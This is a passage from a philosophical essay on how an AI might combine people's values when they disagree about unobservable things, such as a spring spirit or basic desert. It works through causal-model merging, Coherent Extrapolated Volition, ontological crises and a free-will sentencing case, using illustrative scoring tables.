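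If Chen considered the spirit and concluded that its departure makes no difference to illness, the focus sets are the same. The two models then contradict each other about a town with sound drains and no spirit. Neither model can explain the other, so they can't be merged, and Friedenberg and Halpern would call for more experiments.

Friedenberg and Halpern remove any variable that can take only one value, because it can neither cause anything nor be an effect. If Chen considered the spirit and concluded that it doesn't exist, its only value for Chen is "absent", so it drops out of Chen's model. The merged model then adopts Ana's rule, just as if Chen had never heard of spirits. The framework can therefore represent the belief that a spirit has no influence, but not the belief that it doesn't exist.

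The relation also favours the expert who considered more influences. A person who considered fewer influences on a variable can never explain someone who considered those same influences and others. So a fourth resident who blamed illness on the drains, the spirit and a curse might be able to explain Ana.

Friedenberg and Halpern guard against far-fetched explanations by counting how many different background circumstances the richer model needs to reproduce the other model's results. They suggest giving less weight to merged models that need many. Ana's model needs only one, in which the spirit never left, so it gets the best possible score. The guard doesn't help here because nobody has ever dammed the spring, and all the experience Chen relies on comes from years when, on Ana's view, the spirit was present.

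When the models aren't all compatible, Friedenberg and Halpern adapt a weighting method from Alrajeh and colleagues. The decision-maker has to supply a degree of confidence in each expert. The weight of each compatible combination of models is the product of the confidence in each expert it includes and one minus the confidence in each expert it leaves out. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 turns them into probabilities. If the town has a confidence of 0.9 in Chen and 0.2 in each of Ana and Ben, and all their models are compatible, the spirit and the souls each get a probability of about 0.21, and the dam wins. If its confidence in Ana and Ben is 0.3 each, those probabilities rise to about 0.32, and the weir wins.

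### Who may set the probability

To find $p$ with any of these methods, somebody has to choose a starting probability, a way of dividing up the possibilities or a degree of confidence in each resident.

An AI might use its own best estimate, as it would for silt in a reservoir. In a related use, *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) has a language model decide how much weight to give each algorithm when several nearly tie on whether one variable causes another. But observation can't correct an estimate about a spirit that leaves no trace, as it can for silt. Nothing could show that 0.25 was too low, yet the choice between 0.25 and 0.30 decides whether the town floods the spring. Choosing the number is therefore more like making a political decision about how much Ana's belief should count than making a forecast.

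Using the residents' average, which seems more democratic, discounts a minority's objection twice. Suppose one resident in ten is certain that the spirit exists and the others reject it. Averaging sets $p$ at 0.1, so each believer's loss from the dam counts for a tenth of what the believer expects. Believers are also only a tenth of the town, so their objection has a hundredth of the weight it would have if everyone believed. It would have a tenth if the AI added own-model scores. The second discount doesn't arise in an ordinary factual dispute. If one engineer in ten thinks that a dam will burst, the average probability of a burst is low, but a burst would harm everybody in the valley, so the whole town's losses count.

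The average also depends on whom the town asks. Including the sceptical suburbs would lower $p$, and letting Ana's relatives in the next valley vote would raise it.

The town could also use a range of probabilities instead of a single number, an approach Elkin and Pettigrew describe as *imprecise* pooling. If one member's probability is 0.2 and another's is 0.4, the group's is the range from 0.2 to 0.4. For Ana and Chen the range is 0 to 1. Across that range, the weir's total is always at least 24, while the dam's can fall to 10 and that of no works to 0. The town would build the weir if it wanted the best worst case. It would also build the weir if it wanted to limit its regret, because the weir is never more than 6 points behind the best option, while the dam can be 15 behind.

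This works because the weir is nearly as good for Chen as the dam and nearly as good for Ana and Ben as leaving the spring alone. If the ground upstream couldn't support a weir, the town would have to choose between the dam and no works, and the dam would win for any $p$ below 3/4 and lose above it. The best-worst-case rule would choose the dam, which can't score below 10 points, and Ana could fairly ask why her certainty that the spirit exists should count for so little. Even with ranges, someone could still sway the result by attaching enormous stakes to an unlikely entity, which is part of the problem of comparing how strongly people care.

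## Correcting beliefs before combining values

Every way of building a merged world model required somebody to choose a probability for Ana's spirit. Another proposal is to work out what each person would want if they knew the relevant facts, and combine those wants instead of their current ones. Its supporters hope that well-informed people would agree about what exists, so their values would fit into one shared ontology without translation.

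### Fred and the diamond

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which describes what a superintelligent machine should try to do. It begins with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes. He wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his *volition*.

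A person's *extrapolated values* are the values they would hold with more knowledge and better reasoning. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to extrapolate the values of all humanity under four conditions. People would know more, as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes. They would think faster, and so find better ways to achieve their goals. They would be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he didn't hate anyone, the machine should give weight to that wish. Finally, they would have "grown up farther together", so the machine must predict how people would influence one another.

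The machine would act only where the results *cohere*, meaning that many people's extrapolated values strongly agree and few strongly disagree. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so coherence differs from a majority vote. Where the machine can't predict what people would come to want, it should leave their options open. If humanity's extrapolated values are too chaotic to yield an answer, the attempt should fail visibly and safely rather than force one.

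Philosophers had already applied the idea to individuals. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes *full-information accounts*, on which a person's good depends on what they would want if they accurately understood their options. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. Sobel lists Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and John Harsanyi among the many supporters of these accounts. In Brandt's 1979 version, utility is the satisfaction of the desires of one's fully informed self.

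But that self may be a very different person. An uneducated labourer's fully informed self might have learnt mathematics and long to prove theorems, which has little to do with what would be good for the actual labourer. Railton's version avoids this by treating the informed self as an adviser. Zhuang (2025) summarises it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* as the view that something is good for a person if their fully informed and rational self would want the actual person to desire it. Zhuang doubts that the analysis can do everything Railton wanted.

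Harsanyi applied the idea to groups. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed ones and connects reasoned preferences with the factual assumptions behind them. On his approach, a preference that rests on a factual error shouldn't count when we add up people's utilities. If Ana objects to the dam only because she wrongly believes in a spirit, her objection isn't counted.

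Applied to hidden variables, these proposals depend on an argument with three premises:

1. People want their values satisfied in fact, and not only according to their own beliefs.
2. Informed people would converge on one ontology.
3. If becoming informed makes a person drop the object of one of their values, the value has a determinate successor in the new ontology.

If all three hold, an AI can state everyone's informed values in one set of variables and combine them there.

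### Wanting the spirit to be safe in fact

The first premise is the most secure. A comforting story wouldn't satisfy Ana, just as it wouldn't satisfy Wentworth's believer in ghosts. If the spirit had moved to another valley years ago, she presumably wouldn't want the town to go short of water to protect an empty spring.

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why informed desires should have more authority than actual ones if desires are what make things good. We put a fresh battery in a watch so that it matches the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and there would be no reason to improve it. Sobel replies that information gives people an accurate picture of what they are choosing. Similarly, someone testing which ice cream they like best cleans their palate between flavours, even though the answer depends only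 on their own liking.

The spring is an easier case than ice cream because whether a spirit lives there doesn't depend on what Ana wants. Even Enoch's argument therefore allows correcting her belief. His argument is stronger against the step in which Yudkowsky's machine makes people more like who they wish they were, because that step changes their desires.

Another objection is to the idea of a fully informed adviser, which Sobel (1994) calls unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. The pseudonymous writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. To compare two lives properly, the adviser has to know what each is like to live, and some of that can only be learnt by living it. If the adviser lives them one after the other, the first life changes how the second feels. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, the result is separate verdicts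 from different points of view, which may conflict.

Connie Rosati made two related objections in 1995, according to a review by Norlin (1995). The adviser may care about things that the actual person doesn't, so it isn't clear why the person should listen. Somebody who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends it. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could appreciate both a life of close sympathy with others and a life of determined obtuseness, because anybody that adaptable would have no personality of their own, and so no basis for preferring either life.

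Both critics assume that the adviser must know everything and never err. Gwern rejects that requirement because any moral system can make mistakes. Norlin points out that Rosati might accept a weaker account, in which people know all that they are capable of knowing. Correcting Ana's belief seems to require much less than that, because she needs only one fact and doesn't have to live as somebody else.

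Losing her belief in the spirit could change Ana a great deal. She may come to find her old visits to the spring embarrassing or sad, and the present Ana may see no reason to take that woman's advice about it. Gerald Beaulieu, replying to Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, proposes that we treat a person's ideals as part of what motivates them now. If Ana's ideal is to be a more faithful guardian of the spring, it should then carry weight in the extrapolation. Two of Yudkowsky's conditions could then conflict, since knowing more might end her faith while becoming the person she wishes she were would strengthen it. The outcome could depend on which condition the machine applies first. Yudkowsky would let it try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no coherent answer, but we can't use a rule for finding coherence to decide which order is fair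 to Ana.

Yudkowsky is far more cautious about humans extrapolating each other's wishes, because he thinks we predict too unreliably and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A town council would be doing what Yudkowsky warns against if it flooded the spring on the grounds that a better-informed Ana would want it, while the actual Ana protested. He even accepts that the machine might predict that people don't want to be predicted by a machine without an immortal soul, in which case the attempt should end.

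### Whether informed people would agree on what exists

Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect convergence. Some disagreements come from different guesses about simple facts and others from poor reasoning, so more knowledge and faster thought should reduce both. This argument is convincing in the case of the engineers who disagreed about silt in a reservoir, because somebody can measure the silt, just as somebody can open Fred's boxes.

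Nobody can open the spring to check for a spirit. If the spirit's departure would leave no trace, Ana and Chen could learn every observable fact about the valley and still disagree about whether there is a spirit. The machine would have to add "there is no spirit", or "there is one", to what the informed Ana knows. That amounts to setting the probability $p$ in the merged model to 0 or 1, but the machine's choice is harder to see because the result looks like Ana's own opinion.

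The machine could instead give people no verdict and let them reason for longer by their own standards. Yudkowsky leans this way, writing that an extrapolation has to start from a person's present judgement of what is wise because there is nowhere else to find a direction. But people might improve by their own standards and still disagree more strongly. Ana may count a sense of presence at the spring as evidence, and fifty more years of visits might make her surer of the spirit. Chen, who counts only what instruments can register, might become surer that there is nothing there.

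The psychologist Geoffrey Miller and the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed a similar difficulty in an online exchange in 2022. Miller, an atheist, argued that AI researchers ignore religion, although more than 80% of people are religious to some degree and get many of their most important values from their religion. He argued that devout Christians and Muslims want above all to reach heaven, but an AI cannot learn from feedback people give after they die. Miller concluded that researchers who leave out such values have not solved the problem of aligning AI with human values.

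Dai had the opposite worry, that an AI that aligned itself blindly with religious values might lock people into their present beliefs, for instance because they seemed to value faith, and so do great harm by the standards of more enlightened values. Dai suggested, as a half-baked idea, that if we understood what good reasoning consists of, an AI could encourage people to reason well, and they might then give up false beliefs and the values that depended on them.

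Miller answered that an AI built to serve people's idealised values would be a technology for moral enhancement or, less politely, indoctrination. He added that religious people might want the AI to promote faith over reason and revelation over empirical evidence. Dai distinguished encouraging good methods of reasoning from pushing particular conclusions, such as a view on income redistribution. But he agreed that his suggestion would require an understanding of good reasoning that we seriously lack.

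Dai's distinction is useful, but it doesn't produce convergence. What people conclude about spirits and souls depends largely on whether they count revelation as evidence, which is a question about method. An AI that taught everyone to ignore revelation would therefore be deciding the dispute through its choice of method. Miller's objection is the stronger of the two on this point, although Dai's fear of lock-in is a good reason to keep present beliefs open to correction.

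People might still all agree to the procedure. Yudkowsky imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence who fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake. He thinks they would advise an atheist in the same position to extrapolate the values of the whole world, because they expect everyone who learns enough to accept Islam. By the same reasoning, they should follow that advice themselves. If everyone would in fact end up an atheist, Yudkowsky wouldn't want the programmers to find out beforehand, in case they interfered. Ana and Chen might likewise both agree to the procedure, each expecting the other to be corrected. Their agreement would postpone the dispute until the result badly surprised one of them.

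People can agree on all the facts and still have different ontologies. The two people who thought of their nation, one as a population and the other as an essence, already agreed on the facts, and more knowledge gives neither a reason to switch.

Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, in which case his machine would stop. Stopping is a sensible precaution for a superintelligence, but it doesn't let the town in the example avoid choosing, because if the AI shuts down and nobody builds anything, the town gets the "no works" outcome.

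### What could become of Ana's value

Suppose that the spirit doesn't exist and that the informed Ana knows it. The AI still needs to know what she wants now. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the reference site Arbital, begins with an easier case, in which people who value warmth for its own sake learn that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that they go on valuing warmth, now understood as moving particles, rather than despair that the universe contains no real warmth. Warmth was moving particles all along, and only their theory of it was wrong.

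De Blanc's mapping between an agent's old and new models also suits cases like heat, where something real turns out to be made of unfamiliar parts, but a spirit that doesn't exist has no parts to map it to. Dai discusses both kinds of case in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), which describes a robot that collects coins around the house. When a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics, its program crashes because its goals refer to coins and furniture, which the new model doesn't list. Dai thinks human values are in a similar position, since they refer to people and everyday objects, and we have little idea how to restate them in terms of physics.

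*Ontological crisis*, an entry in LessWrong's community encyclopedia, gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter isn't very different from the same world without the gods. A reader replied that a component that turns out to be unreal is much harder to deal with than one that merely isn't fundamental, because anything real can at least be restated in more basic terms.

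As Dai's argument implies, the rest of Ana's world model survives. It still contains the water, Ben and the town, so unlike the robot, she can still rank the three options. But the reader is right that the spirit did not turn out to be anything in the new model, so no fact about the spring determines how she should rank them.

The Arbital article discusses somebody who believes that goodness is whatever God commands, and who then concludes that there is no God. This person could despair of goodness, attach the theory to the closest thing to a God, or go back to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory and reason again from those. All three responses are consistent, so consistency can't decide between them. The article favours going back when an explicit theory grew out of a factual mistake. For example, if someone had decided that what matters about warmth is *caloric*, the fluid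 that scientists once took heat to be, it would be silly for them to look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity.

Ana's value could meet at least three fates.

It might *end*, because the only purpose was to protect the spirit, and without a spirit she wants water, as Chen does. This is true by stipulation in the spring example.

Her concern might *move* to something that played the spirit's role. Perhaps she used to think the spirit kept the spring alive, and now she cares about the clear water, the willows and the birds for their own sake.

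Or it might *settle on the practice of care*. She has brought offerings and cleared weeds for forty years, as her mother did, and she may find she values doing so even if no one receives the offerings.

The choice between them can decide what the town builds. Suppose Ben has lost his belief too, and his value has ended. The scores below for the second and third fates are invented. If Ana's care moves to the living spring, she might score the options as she did before. If it settles on the practice, she might give the weir 8 and the other two options 5 each. With the dam she could tend another spring, and with no works she would keep her spring but lack water.

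| What becomes of Ana's value | Ana's scores: dam, weir, no works | Totals: dam, weir, no works | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends | 10, 8, 0 | 30, 24, 0 | Dam |
| It moves to the living spring | 0, 8, 10 | 20, 24, 10 | Weir |
| It settles on the practice of care | 5, 8, 5 | 25, 24, 5 | Dam |

The evidence about what happens to such values is anecdotal. One reader of Dai's essay described being depressed for about two weeks after they stopped believing that the universe had meaning, and then caring about life more than before. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He learns that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred keeps growing. The Arbital article gives the historical example of belief in souls that God created equal, which helped produce the movement against slavery. Few people who have given up that belief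 would want to give up their opposition to slavery.

These examples count against assuming that a value always ends when its object does, but they don't tell an AI which value should replace Ana's old one. One suggestion in the Arbital article is to ask what you would have come to think if you had always known the truth. If Ana had grown up without believing in the spirit, she might never have visited the spring, and would score the options like Chen. But if we start from the actual Ana and remove the belief, she still has forty years of visits, which may have given her other reasons to love the place. Both procedures are reasonable readings of "what Ana would want if she knew", and they lead to different recommendations.

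The article also leaves open how much of a person's explicit moral thinking an AI should keep. It could keep every theory that doesn't need an enormous stretch, distrust theories reached by fragile reasoning, or start again from feelings alone. One idea is to let a single person look at the outcome and reject it if it is horrifying. But the article points out that ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little we value a glorious death in battle. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that writers usually pick examples where it seems moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis, and describes one where the author doesn't know.

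So the third premise is the weakest. If the object of a person's value doesn't exist, several other values might be able to replace it, and there may be nothing yet in the person that determines which one should. The replacement is usually obvious when the object does exist but turns out to be made of unfamiliar parts.

### The town's choice after correction

Suppose for now that people stop valuing a thing once they stop believing it exists. If Ana and Ben both lose their beliefs, the totals are again 30, 24 and 0, and the dam wins.

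If only Ana loses hers, she scores the dam 10, the weir 8 and no works 0, while Ben still scores them 0, 9 and 10. The totals are 20, 25 and 10, so the weir still wins. If only Ben loses his, the weir wins with 24.

In practice, evidence is likely to correct one belief and leave the other, because some beliefs are easier to test. If Ana had believed that a departing spirit always turns the water bitter, the town could have checked whether the water was bitter. Ben's belief about suffering souls may have no consequences that anyone could check. Correcting only what evidence can correct would then remove objections based on false beliefs that can be tested, while keeping objections based on beliefs that can't. That seems a poor reason to give Ben more influence than Ana over the spring.

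If the believers are right, Chen's beliefs have to be corrected too, and Yudkowsky intends correction to work this way. He writes that if the Pnakotic Manuscripts, a fictional holy book, are truly the source of goodness, "you're covered", because informed people would discover this. If Chen learnt that the spirit and the souls exist but didn't care about them, the totals would stay at 10, 25 and 20, and the weir would win. If Chen came to care about them as Ana cares about the spirit, and so scored the options 0, 8 and 10, the totals would be 0, 25 and 30, and the town would build nothing.

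Correction can therefore recommend any of the three options, depending on facts that nobody can check and on how people would respond to them. The AI can also fairly consider the possibility that the believers are right only if it could come to believe in the spirit. If its training or its rules of evidence exclude spirits from the start, every informed person it imagines will be an unbeliever, and Yudkowsky's reassurance should not comfort Ana.

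### Asking people now

An AI could ask Ana what she would want the town to do if there were no spirit in the spring, and ask Chen what the town should do if there were one, instead of predicting what Ana would want if she were better informed. Persuading either of them to change their mind about the spirit is a separate matter and has its own dangers.

Asking Ana whether her value ends, moves or settles on the practice of care means that nobody else has to pick a successor for her, and she could give an answer that nobody had thought of. The questions treat both sides alike, since Chen has to consider a world with the spirit as seriously as Ana considers one without it. The merged model needs these answers to score options in worlds that a resident thinks impossible.

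The answers don't give the probability of those worlds, however, so the merged model must still estimate it, which is the hard part. Ana may also be a poor judge of how she would feel without her faith. A firm believer might say that nothing about the spring would matter to her then, but find after losing her faith that much of it still did. If Ana knows that the town will use her answer to justify a dam, she has a reason to claim that she would object even without her faith.

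Ana may refuse to answer. Yudkowsky discusses a version of Fred who won't consider that the diamond might be in box B, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition muddled. Ana's refusal needn't be muddled in the same way. Fred will complain when he opens his box and finds it empty, but Ana will never see proof that the spring was empty, so she may never wish that the town had overruled her.

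She might also say that, since nobody can find out, the town should ask her before it touches the spring, whatever it thinks about spirits. Chen could accept or reject that request without deciding whether the spirit exists, and anyone could check whether the town had asked her.

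## Desert and free will as a test case

People with no views about spirits may still value something they cannot observe, such as wrongdoers getting what they deserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), the American Law Institute, which drafts model laws for US states, has made desert the main principle for sentencing in its Model Penal Code. But a court can only infer what defendants deserve from their conduct, motives and state of mind, and people disagree about what it should look for.

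Philosophers mostly argue about *basic desert*. On Derk Pereboom's definition, people deserve blame in this sense just because they did something while understanding that it was wrong, whether or not blaming them would deter or reform anyone. As a test, some philosophers imagine an all-knowing judge who rewards and punishes people after death, when doing so can no longer benefit anyone. Only basic desert could give this judge a reason to treat a murderer worse than a saint.

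Suppose three people are advising a state on sentencing. Leo and Cora both want wrongdoers to get what they deserve in the basic sense. Leo is a *libertarian* about free will, which is unrelated to political libertarianism. He thinks offenders deserve blame only if they could have decided otherwise with exactly the same past, and that people usually can. Cora is a *compatibilist*. She thinks it is enough that the decision was responsive to reasons, meaning roughly that the offender could recognise reasons against the act and would have acted on strong enough ones. A decision can meet Cora's condition even if *determinism* is true, meaning past events and the laws of nature make every later event inevitable. Sam is a *sceptic*, who thinks nobody deserves anything in the basic sense. Caruso and Pereboom defend Sam's view in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*.

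Leo's hidden variable $z_L$ and Cora's hidden variable $z_C$ each equal 1 if an offender deserves blame and 0 if not. The obvious translation between them is $z_L = z_C$.

Cora and Leo agree about ordinary crimes. A burglar who plans a theft, knows that it is wrong, and would have stayed at home on seeing a police car outside is responsive to reasons, so Cora assigns blame. Leo can't observe whether the burglar could have decided otherwise, but he assumes that sane adults who can weigh reasons usually have that ability, so he assigns blame too. Both would excuse a driver who hit a pedestrian during a first epileptic seizure. Because they rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdicts, they might work together for years without noticing that they mean different things by "deserve".

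### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom's best-known argument concerns Professor Plum, who kills a person called White for selfish reasons. It has four versions:

1. Neuroscientists alter Plum's brain by remote control just before he thinks the matter over, so that he reasons selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would one day decide to kill White.
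3. Plum's community trained him to reason this way when he was a young child.
4. Nobody manipulated Plum. Ordinary causes in a deterministic world made him reason this way.

In all four cases, Plum meets the leading compatibilist conditions. For example, he can generally regulate his behaviour by moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him to kill. Pereboom argues that Plum doesn't deserve blame when neuroscientists control him remotely, and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters. He concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the ordinary deterministic world either, and neither does anyone else whose decisions have such causes.

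Leo's variable is 0 in every version, because Plum could not have decided otherwise with the same past. Cora's variable, as defined so far, is 1 in every version. So the translation that worked for burglars fails here, much as the translation of Ana's spirit into salt failed once the town could filter the water.

Cora has two ways to respond. A *hard-line* reply accepts that the cases are alike and holds that Plum deserves blame in all of them, whatever our first reaction. Many people find this hard to believe. A *soft-line* reply looks for a condition that the manipulated Plum fails and the ordinary Plum meets. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes Fischer's strategy as, at least initially, a soft-line reply. Cora might add the condition that nobody else designed the offender's decision. Her variable would then drop to 0 in the first two cases, and perhaps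 in the third, but would stay at 1 in the last one, where Leo's is 0. The translation would therefore still fail, but at a different point. Philosophers have also since devised manipulation cases that involve no outside agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and these pose a further problem for the soft-line reply.

The sceptics have a separate argument against Leo, which uses the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's idea of God rolling the world back and letting events run again. If God went back to the moment before the burglar decided, and the decision was truly undetermined, it could turn out differently although nothing about the burglar had changed. The sceptic concludes that the difference is luck, and that luck can't make anybody deserve blame. Some libertarians answer that the person, rather than any event in the person's brain, causes the decision. Pereboom and Caruso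 reply that this does not fit our best physical theories. Galen Strawson argues that nobody could be truly responsible in any world. We act as we do because of how we are, so to be responsible we would have to have chosen how we are. We would have needed earlier principles to make that choice, and we would have had to choose those too, and so on without end.

These arguments imply that Sam and Cora disagree with Leo in different ways. Sam shares much of Leo's idea of what basic desert would require but thinks that nothing meets it, much as a sceptic about ghosts understands the word but thinks that ghosts don't exist. Cora uses the same word as Leo for a different condition.

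### What people say about determined wrongdoers

The experiments make it doubtful that most people hold either Leo's view or Cora's consistently. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) described two universes to University of Utah students. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including human decisions. Universe B is the same except that earlier events don't completely cause human decisions. More than 90% of the students thought our own universe was more like B.

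The researchers asked some participants whether anybody in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house and kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary. Of this group, 72% said he was fully responsible, compared with 50% for a shorter version of the story.

To test whether emotion explained the difference, Nichols and Knobe compared a rapist with a tax cheat. In Universe A, 64% of students said that the rapist could be fully responsible, and 23% said the same of the tax cheat. In Universe B, the figures were 95% and 89%. Nichols and Knobe think it most likely that strong emotion stops people from applying a theory like Leo's correctly, but they leave open that emotion is part of how people normally judge responsibility. They also pointed out the inconsistency to 19 students and asked which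 judgement to keep. Ten kept the abstract principle, and nine kept the judgement that Bill was responsible.

The samples were small, with only 44 students in the comparison of the rapist and the tax cheat in Universe A. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone collecting values, because the same person may answer like Leo when asked about a principle and like Cora when asked about a murderer. Asking about particular cases helped distinguish Ben's idea of respect for the dead from Dina's, but here a gruesome case may provoke anger that the person would not want to guide policy.

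Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, ran a much larger study, with 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. About half the participants read a version of the story about Bill in a determined universe. The rest read about Martin, who has a chip in his brain that scientists will use to make him kill his friend Adam if he decides not to. Martin decides on his own to kill Adam, so the scientists never interfere. Participants then said whether the killer had acted freely, and rated his control, his blame and the punishment he deserved from 1 to 7.

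| Average answer | Bill, in a determined universe | Martin, with an unused chip |
|---|---|---|
| Acted freely | 47% | 83% |
| Control | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Blame | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Deserved punishment | 5.0 | 6.0 |

On average, people thought Bill had little control but still deserved a good deal of punishment. Ratings differed between the stories by 1.7 points for control but only 0.9 for punishment. The results for Martin are slightly awkward for Leo, because Martin could not have avoided the killing. Leo can reply that Martin could at least have made a different decision before the scientists stepped in.

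Judgments differed greatly by region. In the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, participants mostly judged Martin freer and more blameworthy than Bill. In mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, they assigned the two men similar blame and punishment. Hannikainen and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people in Asia tend to explain behaviour by a person's situation, whereas Westerners look more to character. But the stories also differed in length and in the killer's motive, so it isn't certain that determinism produced the contrast.

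The researchers also excluded 31% of those who read about Bill, because these participants denied that earlier events had brought about the murder. Some may have read carelessly, but others may have been unable to imagine a human decision that had to happen, which is roughly what we would expect of people who think like Leo.

### A sentencing policy without desert

The three advisers disagree most sharply over the *quarantine model*, which Pereboom proposed and Caruso has extended. We sometimes confine carriers of a dangerous disease even though they did nothing to deserve it, because people have a right to protect themselves. The model uses the same right to justify confining dangerous offenders, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

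The analogy also limits what the state may do. The state can't treat offenders more harshly than safety requires, so for some minor crimes it could at most monitor them. It should try to rehabilitate the people it confines, as we try to cure the people we quarantine. It can't confine innocent people to deter others, because innocent people pose no threat. Caruso adds that the state should work on the social causes of crime, as public health officials do with disease.

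The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects that if offenders don't deserve hardship, the state would have to compensate them for their confinement, perhaps by making prison so pleasant that it no longer deterred anyone. Supporters of the quarantine model can answer that we owe quarantined patients decent treatment and a cure, but not luxury. That seems right for a few weeks in hospital, but less obviously so for thirty years of confinement.

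Suppose that the state has three convicted people to sentence. A burglar is likely to go on stealing for about four years. A poisoner killed an aunt for her money, has since become paralysed, and is no danger to anyone. Plum, whom neuroscientists programmed at the beginning of his life, will remain dangerous for about ten years. The advisers might support these invented terms of confinement, in years:

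| | Leo | Cora | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoner | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Plum | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Sam follows the quarantine model. Cora takes the hard line on Plum. Leo thinks Plum deserves no punishment, but accepts that a secure hospital may hold a dangerous person who is not to blame.

### Correcting Leo's belief

The state could try to correct Leo before counting his view. In 2004 the psychologist Joshua Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen argued that popular support for retribution depends on a libertarian idea of free will. They expected neuroscience to discredit that idea and lead people to favour punishment justified by its consequences. Leo's view would then move towards Sam's, and the poisoner would go free.

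The philosopher Manuel Vargas, in a view known as *revisionism*, agrees that ordinary ideas of responsibility are partly libertarian but thinks we should revise them rather than give up on desert. As Caruso and Pereboom describe this position, which they also attribute to Daniel Dennett, judges would go on telling offenders that they deserve their sentences, but the good effects of the practice as a whole, such as deterring wrongdoing and improving wrongdoers, would justify it. A corrected Leo could then keep his 20 years for the poisoner, but this desert would no longer be basic. The judge who sentences people after death has no good effects to pursue, so Vargas's kind of desert would give that judge no reason to treat the murderer worse than the saint. Leo could fairly object that the state had replaced the value he meant by "desert" and kept only the word.

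So even if Leo learnt that determinism was true, the poisoner's sentence could be 0 or 20 years, depending on what happened to his value. Ana's loss of faith left the same kind of gap, and an AI that relied on her extrapolated values would face it again with Leo. In experiments reported in *Forget the Folk*, participants who had read an argument for determinism were more inclined to call determinism compatible with free will than those who had read an argument for indeterminism. This suggests that people who come to accept determinism often move towards Cora's view. The paper's interpretation is that they adjust their theory because they want to preserve moral responsibility.

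*Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, on what happens when people's belief in free will weakens. In a typical experiment, some participants read a passage by Francis Crick arguing that free will is an illusion, and others read a neutral text. Such material lowered belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by 0.17. Nine experiments measured punishment, which fell by 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.07. Larger studies tended to find no effect, and correcting for this pattern reduced the estimate to zero, although the correction is unreliable with so few studies.

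This is weak support for Greene and Cohen's prediction but doesn't refute it. The change in belief was small, and weaker when the researchers measured it after another task, so it probably faded within the session. A society that had given up on free will for a generation might punish quite differently. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) offer another explanation, that people judge a wrongdoer by whether that person was capable of choosing rather than by a general belief in free will. If so, most people use something closer to Cora's variable in practice, whatever they say about free will in general.

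A more basic difficulty is that the advisers disagree only partly about facts. Many physicists and philosophers think quantum mechanics casts doubt on determinism, although determinists can reply that quantum chance makes no difference to people's choices. But even if physics settled whether determinism is true, Leo and Cora would still disagree about what desert requires, and Sam rejects basic desert either way. To correct Leo, the state would have to decide a philosophical argument, and it has no better claim to do so than he does.

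### Translating or agreeing on sentences

If the state adopts the translation $z_L = z_C$, courts will apply Cora's test to everybody. Leo gets the sentences he wants for the burglar and the poisoner, but Plum serves ten years more than Leo thinks right. The state might accept that, since nobody can yet program a person from birth.

Real courts see weaker versions of Plum's case, however. Nichols and Knobe mention Robert Harris, a murderer who showed no remorse and had suffered horrible abuse as a child. They also gave students a story about a genetic condition that leads people to do terrible things, for which doctors later find a cheap pill. The students held people who had the condition before the pill existed less responsible when asked about them in general than when asked about one of them, Bill, who had killed his family. Leo and Cora will disagree more often as scientists get better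 at tracing crimes to their causes. The law could make an exception for offenders whose decisions somebody else engineered, but this would cover Plum and not people with a harmful gene.

Leo's concept of desert can't be translated into Sam's terms, because Sam assigns every offender a desert of 0, which can't distinguish the burglar from the driver who had a seizure. Sam's values can be translated for Leo and Cora, because Sam cares about how dangerous people are, which they both understand and which can be tested against reoffending rates.

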